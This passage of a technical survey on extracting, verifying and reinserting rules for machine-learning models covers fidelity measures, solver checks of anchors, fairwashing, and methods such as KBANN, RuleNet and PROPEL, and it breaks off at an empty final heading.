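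To measure fidelity, Alkhatib and colleagues had to turn each collection of rules into a classifier. They used naive Bayes, which treats each rule as a separate piece of evidence and combines them into a probability for each class. The comparison covered 20 datasets, with boosted trees as the black box. Both CEGA and GLocalX, an earlier method that merges similar local rules into more general ones, started from anchors.

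| Dataset | Fidelity, anchors | Rules | Fidelity, GLocalX | Rules | Fidelity, CEGA | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.78 | 39 | 0.43 | 25 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Adult income | 0.91 | 378 | 0.85 | 23 | 0.88 | 7 |
| COMPAS | 0.89 | 168 | 0.90 | 78 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.84 | 842 | 0.28 | 158 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.91 | 147 | 0.71 | 27 | 0.89 | 8 |

CEGA's fidelity was about two points lower than that of the full collection of anchors, but it used about a twentieth as many rules. Its fidelity was lower on 13 datasets, higher on five and equal on two. The difference between CEGA and anchors in the area under the ROC curve, another measure of agreement, was not statistically significant. Both were significantly better than GLocalX on this measure.

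The direction of the rules contributed to this result. Alkhatib and colleagues ran CEGA once with characteristic rules and once with discriminative rules, both times using SHAP, which uses game theory to score each feature's contribution to a prediction. On German credit, 29 characteristic rules reached a fidelity of 0.80 and 110 discriminative rules reached 0.78. Characteristic rules had a significant advantage in area under the curve across the 20 datasets.

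However, these fidelities were measured for the rules and naive Bayes together. A reader with only the six rules for German credit would have to work out how to weigh them, and would probably match the model less often.

A high confidence value in CEGA means that the explanations consistently link a feature with a class, even if few cases in that class have the feature. For German credit with SHAP, CEGA lists "if bad, then the loan is for education" at 0.993 and "if bad, then the loan is for a new car" at 0.987. Each loan in the data has one purpose, so these values cannot be shares of bad customers. They describe the sets of items from the first step, where CEGA also adds a feature to one class when its absence counts towards the other.

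## How faithful are the rules to the model?

Fidelity is an average over test cases, so it depends on who is in the test set. Suppose the bank's rules match its model on 960 of 1,000 past applicants, 50 of whom are over 70. If the rules match on 940 of the 950 younger applicants and 20 of the 50 older ones, overall fidelity is 0.96, but among the older applicants it is only 0.40. It could be lower still. For a group that makes up a share $s$ of the test set, an overall fidelity of $F$ guarantees only that

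$$F_{\text{group}} \ge 1 - \frac{1 - F}{s}$$

which is 0.20 for the older applicants. For a group of 40 people or fewer, the guarantee disappears.

Unequal classes cause a similar problem. If the model refuses 5% of applicants, the single rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 0.95 and describes none of the refusals. Cohen's kappa, an alternative measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{F - F_e}{1 - F_e}$$

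Here $F_e$ is the agreement expected if the rules and the model gave each output as often as they do now, but independently of each other. For "approve everyone", $F_e$ is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

Rules can also match the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Suppose everyone in the test set with under two years in their job rents their home, and everyone else owns one. A rule about renting then has the same fidelity as a rule about time in the job, even if the model ignores housing. The two rules disagree only on applicants who own a home but have a new job, or who rent but have had the same job for years. Recalculating fidelity on the same test set would never reveal the difference, but an auditor who can query the model could invent such an applicant and check which rule matches the output.

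### What two accuracies reveal about fidelity

Some papers report how accurate the model and the rules are, but not how often they agree. With two classes, the accuracies still set limits on fidelity. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $q$ the accuracy of the rules and $a$ the share of cases on which both are right. Both are wrong on a share $1 - p - q + a$, and with only two classes, two wrong answers must be the same answer. Therefore

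$$F = a + (1 - p - q + a) = 1 - p - q + 2a$$

The share $a$ can be no larger than the smaller of $p$ and $q$, and no smaller than 0 or $p + q - 1$. Substituting these extremes gives

$$|p + q - 1| \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|$$

These limits apply to NeuroRule, which evolves rules to match a network's outputs. Kodavanti and colleagues report no fidelity on test cases. They do not state outright that they scored the test results against the true labels, but a network always agrees with itself, so its scores below 1 must be accuracies, and the paper compares the rules with the network on the same scale. The limits also hold for averages over runs, provided that each run tests the network and its rules on the same cases. For the breast cancer and heart disease data, they are:

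| Dataset and split | Fidelity within the training range | Fidelity outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 0.947 | 0.668 to 0.850 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 0.917 to 0.959 | 0.825 to 0.949 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 0.824 to 0.974 | 0.920 to 0.946 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 0.788 to 0.988 | 0.606 to 0.948 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 0.756 to 0.996 | 0.588 to 0.900 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 0.788 to 0.984 | 0.576 to 0.862 |

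In the first row, the network made no errors within the training range, so the rules agreed with it exactly when they were right, and their fidelity equals their accuracy. Outside the range, the network's accuracy was 0.759 and the rules' was 0.909, so fidelity was at most 0.850. Fidelity therefore fell by at least 9.7 percentage points when the same rules were tested on patients with more extreme measurements.

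The network was wrong about 24.1% of the patients outside the range and the rules about 9.1%, so the rules must disagree with the network on at least 15% of these patients and can reproduce at most 38% of its errors. A hospital that used the rules to find out how its network fails on unusual patients would miss most of the failures.

### Agreement on features

Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, set three conditions for an ideal explanation. The rules should give the same outputs as the model, use the same features and rank those features in the same order of importance. They measure the first with Cohen's kappa and the second with the overlap between two sets of features:

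$$\nu = \frac{|F(R) \cap F(M)|}{|F(R) \cup F(M)|}$$

$F(R)$ contains the features in a rule, and $F(M)$ contains the same number of the model's most important features. If a rule tests missed payments and time in the job, while the model relies most on missed payments and income, one of the three features is in both sets and the overlap is 0.33. To compare rankings, Kozielski and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

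They tested random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees on 30 datasets. For each case, their program learned one rule from data labelled with the black box's outputs. On test data, the average kappa between these rules and the black box was 0.82 or 0.83, but the rules mostly tested different features from the ones the black box relied on. A second version of the program considered features in order of their importance to the black box, which raised the agreement considerably:

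| Black box | Overlap, ordinary rules | Overlap, guided rules | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

For a rule with three features, an overlap of 0.2 means only one of them is among the model's top three. Kozielski and colleagues could run Anchors on only 21 of the datasets because of the computing time. Its average overlaps were between 0.34 and 0.52.

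The guided rules had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers scored them on the same ranking that had guided them. The guidance also reduced agreement on outputs (kappa), slightly when each case had its own ranking and clearly when all cases shared one, as they do in the table.

The study also gives more reason to doubt that querying a model always helps. Kozielski and colleagues conclude that rules learned from the black box's outputs match it better than rules learned from the original labels, with two exceptions, both involving the settings they went on to use. With those settings, switching from labels to outputs lowered average kappa on test data from 0.84 to 0.83 for random forests and from 0.84 to 0.82 for boosted trees, but raised it from 0.76 to 0.83 for support vector machines.

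In the credit example, one applicant satisfies two rules with opposite conclusions. The first rule predicts "good" if the instalment is between 75.18 and 76.12. The second predicts "bad" if the loan is between 1,804 and 1,843 and the instalment is at most 100.69. Both rules have a precision of 1 on the data, which is possible only if nobody in the data satisfied both. The model's output for this applicant was "good", so the second rule does not always match the model, even though it made no errors on the data.

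Feature agreement is only as reliable as the importance ranking it uses. The shared rankings come from permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs. The individual rankings come from SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, a type of score from game theory. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, argues that even exact Shapley values can rank features misleadingly. One of his examples is a function of four yes/no features that returns 0 for the case (0, 0, 1, 1). Checking all 16 inputs gives two minimal sets of features that force this output, {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Feature 3 is in neither set but has a Shapley value of 0.083, while feature 4 has a value of exactly 0. A rule that follows this ranking would use feature 3, which is irrelevant, before feature 4.

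### Testing anchors with a solver

An anchor's estimated precision applies only to the kind of artificial cases the method samples. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked anchors against every possible input instead. They translated boosted trees into logical and arithmetic constraints and used the solver Z3 to search for a case that satisfies the anchor but gets a different output. If Z3 proves that no such case exists, the anchor's conditions guarantee the output.

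Their introductory example is a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. For a pit viper, the model returns "reptile", and the anchor is "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model returns "amphibian". The model consists of seven one-question trees, none of which tests for hair or teeth, so half of the anchor's conditions have no effect on the output. A sufficient explanation needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

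The main experiment used five datasets and models with 50 trees per class. Ignatiev and colleagues explained every distinct case in each dataset and checked the anchors with the solver. They also used the solver to repair or shorten each anchor into a minimal sufficient explanation for comparison.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample (%) | Sufficient, but with unnecessary conditions (%) | Sufficient and minimal (%) | Average conditions, anchors | Average conditions, minimal explanations |
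|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Online loans | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The loan model is the exception, probably because one or two features determine most of its outputs. On German credit, the minimal explanations averaged nine conditions, and even the shortest sufficient ones averaged 6.3, while the anchors had about two.

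LIME's explanations had counterexamples in 24.0% of cases on the loan data and between 61.3% and 94.1% on the other datasets. On four of the five datasets, the rate was lower than for anchors, although the original anchors study had found anchors more accurate than LIME. The comparison favours LIME, however, because LIME must be given the number of features to return, and Ignatiev and colleagues gave it the size of an explanation that the solver had already proved sufficient.

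An anchor with a precision of 0.99 has exceptions by definition, so a counterexample does not show that its stated precision is wrong. The table also counts one exception in a million the same as one in three, and the solver searches combinations of features that may never occur together, such as an unemployed 19-year-old with a large salary. The failure rates therefore show that anchors are rarely guarantees, but not how often they mislead someone about a realistic case. Marques-Silva goes further and calls the usefulness of such explanations one of the field's "myths", because a person who reads an anchor as sufficient will overlook features that matter.

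### Counting the exceptions

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how common the exceptions are. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because a program can translate such a network exactly into a logical formula. A model counter then estimates how many inputs satisfy the anchor and how many of those get the predicted class. Dividing the second number by the first gives the anchor's precision over the whole input space.

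The formulas are very large even for small networks. A network for the income data, with about 25 units per layer, became a formula with 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Exact counting would take too long, so Narodytska and colleagues used an approximate counter. Its formal guarantee allows each count to be wrong by a factor of 1.8, so the ratio of two counts could be wrong by a factor of more than three. They rely instead on earlier tests, in which the observed error was about 4%.

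They tested anchors for income, loans and rearrest, first over all combinations of feature values and then only over combinations close to the original case. The anchors' precision was fairly close to the method's stated figure on some datasets and well below it on others.

Counting gives every combination equal weight, while the anchors came from samples that resembled the data, so some of the disagreement could come from the choice of distribution. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) addresses this by also running the anchors method on uniformly sampled data. With either kind of sample, the anchors failed to be both short and precise.

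That study used decision trees as the models to explain, so the researchers could read how each tree had reached its output. The anchors often included features that the tree had not tested for the case in question. An explanation that includes such a feature misdescribes the steps the tree took, but it can still be right about what determines the output. Suppose a tree tests debt first, then income if the debt is high or savings if it is low. The tree approves an applicant with high debt, a good income and good savings after testing only debt and income. "Good income and good savings" is also sufficient, because an applicant with both is approved whatever the debt.

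*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) distinguishes sufficiency from consistency, two other properties that are easy to confuse. Sufficiency is the probability that a case satisfying the conditions of an explanation gets the output being explained. For anchors, this is the same as precision. Consistency is that probability among only the cases that received the explanation. Suppose 400 applicants have a missed payment, and the model refuses 240 and approves 160. If the bank gives "missed payment" as the reason only to refused applicants, its explanations are perfectly consistent, but their sufficiency is 240/400 = 0.60. Someone who sees only the refusal letters would not know about the 160 approvals.

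### Why checking a rule can be hard

Ignatiev and colleagues took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average to check an explanation on four of their datasets, and 1.33 seconds on German credit. But no method is likely to be fast for every neural network. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proved that deciding whether a set of rules holds for every input is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which return their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists. Such a method would show that P equals NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

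To show that the problem is this hard, Wurm turns a famous logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about a rule. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The network uses a small block of units that limits a number to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{clip}(t) = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(t - 1))$$

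The construction has four steps:

1. Give each variable an input $x$ between 0 and 1. Compute $\text{clip}(2x - 1)$ for "A" and $\text{clip}(1 - 2x)$ for "not A". At most one of these is above 0.
2. For each clause, add the values of its three parts and clip the sum. The result is 0 if all three parts are 0.
3. Add the results for all $q$ clauses, subtract $q - 1$ and apply ReLU. The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.
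4. Ask whether the rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds for this network.

The rule holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle. The result covers ordinary rules with one feature per condition, M-of-N rules and oblique rules. It also covers networks whose units are only on or off.

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules contradicts itself and whether it determines an output for every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard when conditions can combine "and", "or" and "not" freely. Most extraction methods produce simpler rules that join conditions only with "and". Contradictions are easier to find in these rules, because a program can check each pair for rules that apply to the same input but give different conclusions. Finding an applicant whom no rule covers remains hard, because that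 applicant could have any combination of features.

Another of Wurm's theorems shows that a finite set of ordinary, oblique or M-of-N rules can determine the exact numerical output of a ReLU network only if that output is constant. If the output varies, a slightly different function always satisfies the same rules. This matters less for a classifier, since a user needs only the class. A ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, so oblique rules can describe its classes exactly, though this may take an enormous number of them. Rules that test one feature at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary.

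Useful checks are possible even though verification is hard in the worst case. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but the 2019 solver tests had checked thousands of anchors on boosted trees. For larger networks, a verifier can check only small changes around one case, as the formal methods for images do. Sampling works for any model that an auditor can query. If 300 random applicants satisfy a rule's conditions and the model gives all of them the class the rule predicts, the auditor can be 95% confident that exceptions make up no more than 1% of such applicants. This conclusion applies only to the population the sample came from, and the exceptions could still include everyone in a small group.

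### Rules designed to mislead

A company that wants to hide something about its model can choose rules that are faithful on average but wrong on the cases that would reveal it. Suppose the bank's model approves 540 of 900 applicants from a majority group (60%) and 40 of 100 from a minority (40%). A rule list that copies the model, except that it approves 20 more minority applicants, would approve 60% of both groups. The list looks fair when judged by approval rates, and its fidelity is 0.98 because it differs from the model on only 20 of the 1,000 applicants.

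If the smaller group makes up a share $s$ of applicants and the approval rates differ by $d$, rules that hide the whole difference can have a fidelity of up to $1 - sd$. With two groups of equal size, hiding a gap of 20 points lowers fidelity by at least ten points. When the minority is smaller, the same gap can be hidden with less loss of overall fidelity. Whether a short, readable list can get close to this limit depends on the data, because its conditions have to pick out suitable applicants.

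Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that a computer can search for such lists. Their method goes through many possible rule lists and favours short ones that match an unfair model closely but treat the groups more equally than the model does. On real datasets, it found lists with high fidelity that were considerably less unfair than the model itself. The same approach worked for explaining individual decisions, where the company needs only one acceptable-looking reason for each person. They called the practice "fairwashing".

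Rules can also conceal which features a model uses. Suppose a model refuses all 200 members of an ethnic group and approves the other 800 applicants. If 190 of the 200 live in one district, along with 16 of the other applicants, the rule "refuse if the applicant lives in that district" disagrees with the model on only 10 + 16 = 26 people. Its fidelity is 0.974, although it does not use ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied misleading explanations of this kind, which replace a forbidden feature with correlated ones. In their study, such explanations led domain experts to trust a model they had reason to reject.

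An auditor with access to the model itself can detect both tricks. In the first example, fidelity is 1.00 for the majority and 0.80 for the minority, and in every disagreement the model refuses an applicant whom the list approves. The auditor could also find the gap without the rules, by comparing the model's approval rates for the two groups. In the second example, the auditor can change an applicant's ethnicity, keep the district the same and see whether the output changes. Someone who receives only the rules and a fidelity score can do none of this. A company could also use one model for the audit and another for its customers.

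### Readable models instead of explained ones

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, starting with the problem that the explanations do not always match the model. If an explanation always matched, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it is wrong for some people, who usually cannot tell that they are among them. If a bank's rules have a fidelity of 0.90, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision that the model did not make. Rudin also disputes the usual justification for black boxes, that they are more accurate. She argues that for tables of meaningful features, a carefully built readable model is often just as good, so the bank should use one from the start.

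Garouani and colleagues report that some researchers expect accuracy to fall as models become easier to read, while others consider this trade-off uncommon in practice. Craven's heart disease results support both sides. The best tree learned directly from the labels was about eight percentage points less accurate than the network, a large loss for a hospital that refuses to use networks. But the tree that TREPAN extracted from the network was only 1.3 points less accurate, so a hospital could use it in place of the network.

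Marques-Silva objects to the other half of the argument, that readable models explain themselves. He had helped write the 2019 study of anchors, which described decision trees and rule lists as "readily interpretable", and by 2023 he called this belief a myth. One of his examples is a rule list over six yes/no features. With letters in place of his numbered features, it begins:

1. If A and C, return 1.
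2. Otherwise, if B, D and F, return 0.
3. Otherwise, if C and not A, return 1.
4. Otherwise, if D and F, return 0.

When A and C are false and B, D and F are true, the second rule applies, so a reader would probably give "B, D and F" as the reason for the 0. These conditions are not sufficient, because a case that also has A and C gets a 1 from the first rule. B is not necessary either, because when C is false, the first and third rules cannot apply, and D and F lead to a 0 through the second or fourth rule. The minimal explanation is therefore "D and F, but not C", which omits B from the second rule and adds the condition that C is false.

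This shows that people can misread a rule list, but it weakens Rudin's case less than Marques-Silva suggests. He concedes that interpretability may have no rigorous definition and chooses to equate it with short explanations that contain nothing unnecessary. Many readable models fail that standard. Yet a person can still follow the list to the right output every time, and a solver can find the minimal explanation when someone needs it. An unnecessary condition makes an explanation longer than it has to be, which is less serious than the false account of a decision that an unfaithful surrogate gives.

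Marques-Silva's alternative is to compute sufficient explanations from the black box itself. Such an explanation is exactly true of the model and does not replace it, so it avoids Rudin's dilemma for single decisions. He acknowledges that these methods scale poorly to complex models, which most need explanation.

Rudin's advice is for whoever chooses the model. A regulator, a journalist or an applicant refused by a bank has to deal with the model the bank already uses. They can argue that the bank should replace it, but they first need an accurate description of how it behaves, including its mistakes, to show what is wrong with it.

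## What happens when rules are put back into the network?

A regulator can only describe the bank's model, but the bank's own engineers can change it. Once they have extracted rules from the network, they can put those rules into a new network and train that one too. The complete loop has four steps:

1. Train a network on labelled cases.
2. Extract rules from it.
3. Insert the rules into a network through its structure, its starting weights or its training loss.
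4. Train this network on the cases and return to step 2.

Extraction can remove noise, as it did when the M-of-N method dropped weak links, but it also removes whatever the rules cannot express. For example, if the bank's network becomes steadily more likely to refuse as debt rises, a rule with a threshold at 40% treats a debt of 39% the same as no debt.

Inserting the rules gives the new network a structure, so training starts from combinations of features that already worked instead of from random weights. If that structure stays fixed, the network cannot recover the detail that rule extraction left out. Training that can change the structure may recover this detail, but it may also change the network so much that the rules no longer describe it.

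Alternating between a network and rules adds no observations, and neither does querying a network. Any improvement must come from simplification, a structure that suits the problem, or outside knowledge such as an expert's rules.

### How a rule becomes weights

The classic insertion method is KBANN, which *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes in detail. KBANN builds a network from an expert's rules and trains it. M-of-N extraction can then turn the trained network back into rules.

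KBANN creates one unit for each rule. Every condition that must hold gets a link with weight $\omega$, and every condition that must not hold gets a link with weight $-\omega$. If $P$ conditions must hold, the unit's threshold is

$$\theta = \left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\omega$$

Towell and Shavlik usually set $\omega$ to 4. Take the rule "refuse if there is high debt and a new job, and no guarantor". Two conditions must hold, so the threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The unit's activation is then:

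| High debt | New job | Guarantor | Total input | Total minus threshold | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own hidden unit. Another unit combines them with weights of $\omega$ and a threshold of $\omega/2$, so any one active rule switches it on. Connecting all the conditions directly to a single unit would not work, because with the rules "A and B" and "C and D", any threshold low enough for both pairs would also be met by "A and C".

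The small activations of units that should be off can add up. Suppose the bank has five rules for refusal and an applicant narrowly misses the conditions of every one. Each rule's unit still sends 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 to the output, for a total of 2.4. The threshold is 2, so the network refuses the applicant even though no rule applies. A larger $\omega$ prevents this, but it pushes the activations closer to 0 and 1, where training changes the weights more slowly.

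The expert may have overlooked something, so KBANN also adds input features missing from the rules, extra hidden units if the user wants them, and links with weights near zero. Ordinary training then adjusts all the weights.

A network built this way starts with activations near 0 or 1, even where the rules are wrong, and this makes its mistakes hard to correct. With the usual squared error, the correction at an output unit is proportional to $(d - a)\,a(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the activation and $d$ the desired value. If $a$ is 0.02 and should be 1, this product is only 0.019. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, for which the correction is proportional to $d - a$, or 0.98 in this case.

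They also considered a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values $w_i^0$:

$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i^0)^2}{1 + (w_i - w_i^0)^2}$$

Each weight can add at most $\lambda$ to the penalty, so strong evidence in the data can still overturn part of a rule. The penalty makes trained networks easier to read, but none of the 1994 experiments used it.

### What the DNA rules contributed

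The promoter rules show how much a poor set of rules can help. They require a sequence to match exact patterns in two regions where a protein attaches to the DNA, and to have the right "conformation", or twist. These requirements are so strict that the rules recognise none of the 53 promoters in the data. They therefore classify half of the 106 sequences correctly, which is no better than guessing.

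Yet a network built from these rules made fewer errors on new sequences than six methods that learned only from examples, including an ordinary network. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the rules specifying both which positions matter and how to group them into useful intermediate concepts.

The advantage was largest with small training sets, where KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary network on both DNA problems. On promoters, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its error rate with all 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. With all 80, KBANN's error rate was still about four points lower.

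On splice junctions, the ordinary network overtook it and was about two points better with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the splice-junction rules were too sparse to help much, or that they held the network close to the expert's solution when there was enough data to find a better one.

According to Towell and Shavlik, the promoter network had learned to ignore conformation after training, and the rules extracted from it accepted imperfect matches in the other two regions. EITHER, a program that edits rules directly, also dropped the conformation rules, so their removal probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of the network. But editing rules directly was significantly less accurate. Towell and Shavlik suggest that this is because a network can revise a rule in very small steps, whereas a rule-editing program has to add or delete whole conditions.

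Networks can also contribute rules the expert never had. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted revised versions of the original rules and rules for features the network constructed during training.

### RuleNet: projecting the weights onto rules

KBANN goes through the cycle of inserting and extracting rules once. RuleNet, an early system from 1991, extracts rules and puts them back into the network several times during a single training session. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky call this "iterative projection" in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*.

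The task is to rewrite four-letter strings. One rule turns *hedk* into *kheh* by copying the fourth letter to the front, writing an *h*, then copying the second letter and the first. The rule applies if the first letter belongs to one category (*f*, *g* or *h*) or the third letter belongs to another (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d* or *i*). RuleNet must learn the categories, conditions and rewriting steps together, using only pairs of strings from before and after rewriting.

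Some of its units sort letters into categories. Each rule also has a condition unit, which responds to categories in particular positions, and a set of action weights $A_i$, which rewrites the string. The condition units compete, and each contributes to the output in proportion to its share of the activation:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma(\text{net}_i)}{\sum_j \sigma(\text{net}_j)} \qquad y = \sum_i p_i A_i x$$

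Here $x$ is the input string in numerical form, $y$ is the output, $\text{net}_i$ is the total input to condition unit $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Most settings of these weights do not correspond to any rule, so McMillan and colleagues defined templates, which are patterns of weights that do. A condition template sets one or two weights to a common value $\varphi$ and the others to zero. The bias is $-1.5\varphi$ if two conditions must both hold, and $-0.5\varphi$ if one is enough. An action template makes each output position either a copy of one input letter or a fixed letter.

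Projection finds the best $\varphi$ for each template and replaces the learned weights with the closest match. Suppose a condition unit looks at two positions, with three categories, N, X and Y, in each. Its weights are 0.2, 3.1 and 0.1 for the first position and 0, 0.3 and 2.7 for the second, with a bias of −4.1. Three of the templates then compare as follows:

| Template | Best $\varphi$ | Squared distance from the learned weights |
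|---|---|---|
| X in position 1 | 4.12 | 12.63 |
| X in position 1 or Y in position 2 | 3.49 | 6.46 |
| X in position 1 and Y in position 2 | 2.81 | 0.25 |

The unit becomes "X in position 1 and Y in position 2". The small weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 disappear, whether they were noise or part of a finer pattern, and training resumes without them. The letter categories stay in ordinary weights because McMillan and colleagues believed that real categories, such as nouns, are too irregular to define with explicit conditions.

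Training begins with a single rule. After 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, RuleNet projects the weights and adds another rule, repeating this until the rules cover every training example. In one run, the examples came from five hidden rules. RuleNet had two rules covering 24.5% of the examples after 8,000 passes, three covering 52% after 12,000, and five covering all of them after 20,000. The five matched the hidden rules except for the category names.

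McMillan and colleagues compared RuleNet with an ordinary network and with a gated network, which has much the same structure as RuleNet but no templates. All three learned the training strings perfectly. On new strings, the percentages they rewrote correctly were very different:

| Hidden rules | Training strings | RuleNet | Gated network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 120 | 100 | 22 | 27 |
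| 3 | 45 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 45 | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 | 27 | 35 |

This is a large gain, but the researchers had generated every string from the kind of rule that the templates allow, so projection could lose almost nothing. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of projection, because RuleNet constrained its weights to stay near the templates throughout training and added its rules one by one, and the gated network did neither. A version of RuleNet with these two features but no projection would have been a better control.

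RuleNet did less well on a language task whose rules nobody had written in advance. The task was to assign roles to the parts of sentences, such as recognising that the fork in "The boy ate the pasta with the fork" is an instrument. RuleNet found six rules that covered 97% of the 152 training sentences and gave the right roles for 84% of 1,307 test sentences. McMillan and colleagues report no result for another network on this task.

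### Rules in the training loss

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, add rules through the loss and leave the network's structure and starting weights unchanged. Their projection changes the network's outputs, whereas RuleNet's changes the network's weights.

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $y$ for case $x$. Each rule $l$ has a value $r_l(x, y)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how well that class satisfies the rule. At each training step, the method looks for probabilities $q$ that stay close to $p$ but violate the rules less. The solution is

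$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(-C\sum_l \lambda_l\,(1 - r_l(x, y))\right)$$

where $\lambda_l$ is the confidence in rule $l$, $C$ sets the overall strength of the rules, and the symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The network then learns from the true label $y^*$ and from $q$ together:

$$\text{loss} = (1 - \alpha)\,\ell(y^*, p) + \alpha\,\ell(q, p)$$

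Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two targets.

Suppose the bank's network gives an applicant with a missed payment a 0.30 probability of refusal, and the bank inserts the rule "if missed payment, refuse" with $C\lambda = 2$. Approval violates the rule, so its probability shrinks from 0.70 to 0.70 × $e^{-2}$ = 0.095. After rescaling, the projected probability of refusal is 0.30/0.395 = 0.76. If the true label is "approve" and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the combined target for refusal is 0.38, which is higher than the network's original 0.30 because of the rule but lower than 0.76 because of the label.

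The projection changes as the network does, so the method recalculates it at every step. The rules stay the same, because people supply them and the procedure doesn't extract new ones.

One of Hu and colleagues' rules is that the sentiment of a film review of the form "A but B", such as "slow but moving", should follow the sentiment of B. Training with this rule raised accuracy on a standard set of review sentences from 87.2% to 88.8%, or to 89.3% if they also applied the projection to the finished network's outputs. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) repeated the experiment with many more random starting weights and found that learning from the projection had no real effect on average. A gain of one or two points in a single comparison can come from chance differences in the starting weights.

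### PROPEL: alternating between a program and a network

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, let both halves change. Their method, PROPEL, learns policies, which choose an action for each situation, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. The readable policies are short programs with if-then conditions and simple controllers. Programs are hard to improve by small steps, because changing a condition can alter the behaviour abruptly. Networks improve easily but are hard to read. PROPEL alternates between them:

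1. Start with a program.
2. Add a network's output to the program's output, and train the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.
3. Search for a program that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible.
4. Return to step 2 with the new program.

The search in step 3 is another projection, from the policies that a program and a network can form together onto those that a program can express alone. The method also lets the new program drive, and computes the action that the combined policy would have taken in each situation that arises. Otherwise the program would learn only from the situations that arise when the combined policy, which drives better, is in control.

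The analysis compares the programs $g_1, \dots, g_T$ from $T$ rounds with the best possible program $g^*$. If $J$ is the cost of a policy, then with a suitable learning rate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(g_t)\right] - J(g^*) = O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \varepsilon} + \beta\right)$$

The number $\varepsilon$ bounds the error of each projection, $\sigma$ reflects the noise in the training signal, and $\beta$ is the signal's bias, which arises partly because training adjusts the network but not the program. More rounds shrink the $1/T$ term and leave the others unchanged. If the imitation in step 3 is poor, the programs stay at some distance from the best one however long the loop runs. The guarantee is also relative to the best program, which may be worse than a network.

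The theorem also assumes that the cost is convex, meaning that the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. Driving breaks this assumption. Passing an obstacle on the left or on the right is safe, but averaging the two steers the car into it. The theorem therefore explains why the alternation is reasonable but does not guarantee that it works on a real road. In a car-racing simulator, the programs completed tracks on which a purely neural learner often crashed, and they generalized better to tracks not used in training.

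### Compiling clinical rules into a network

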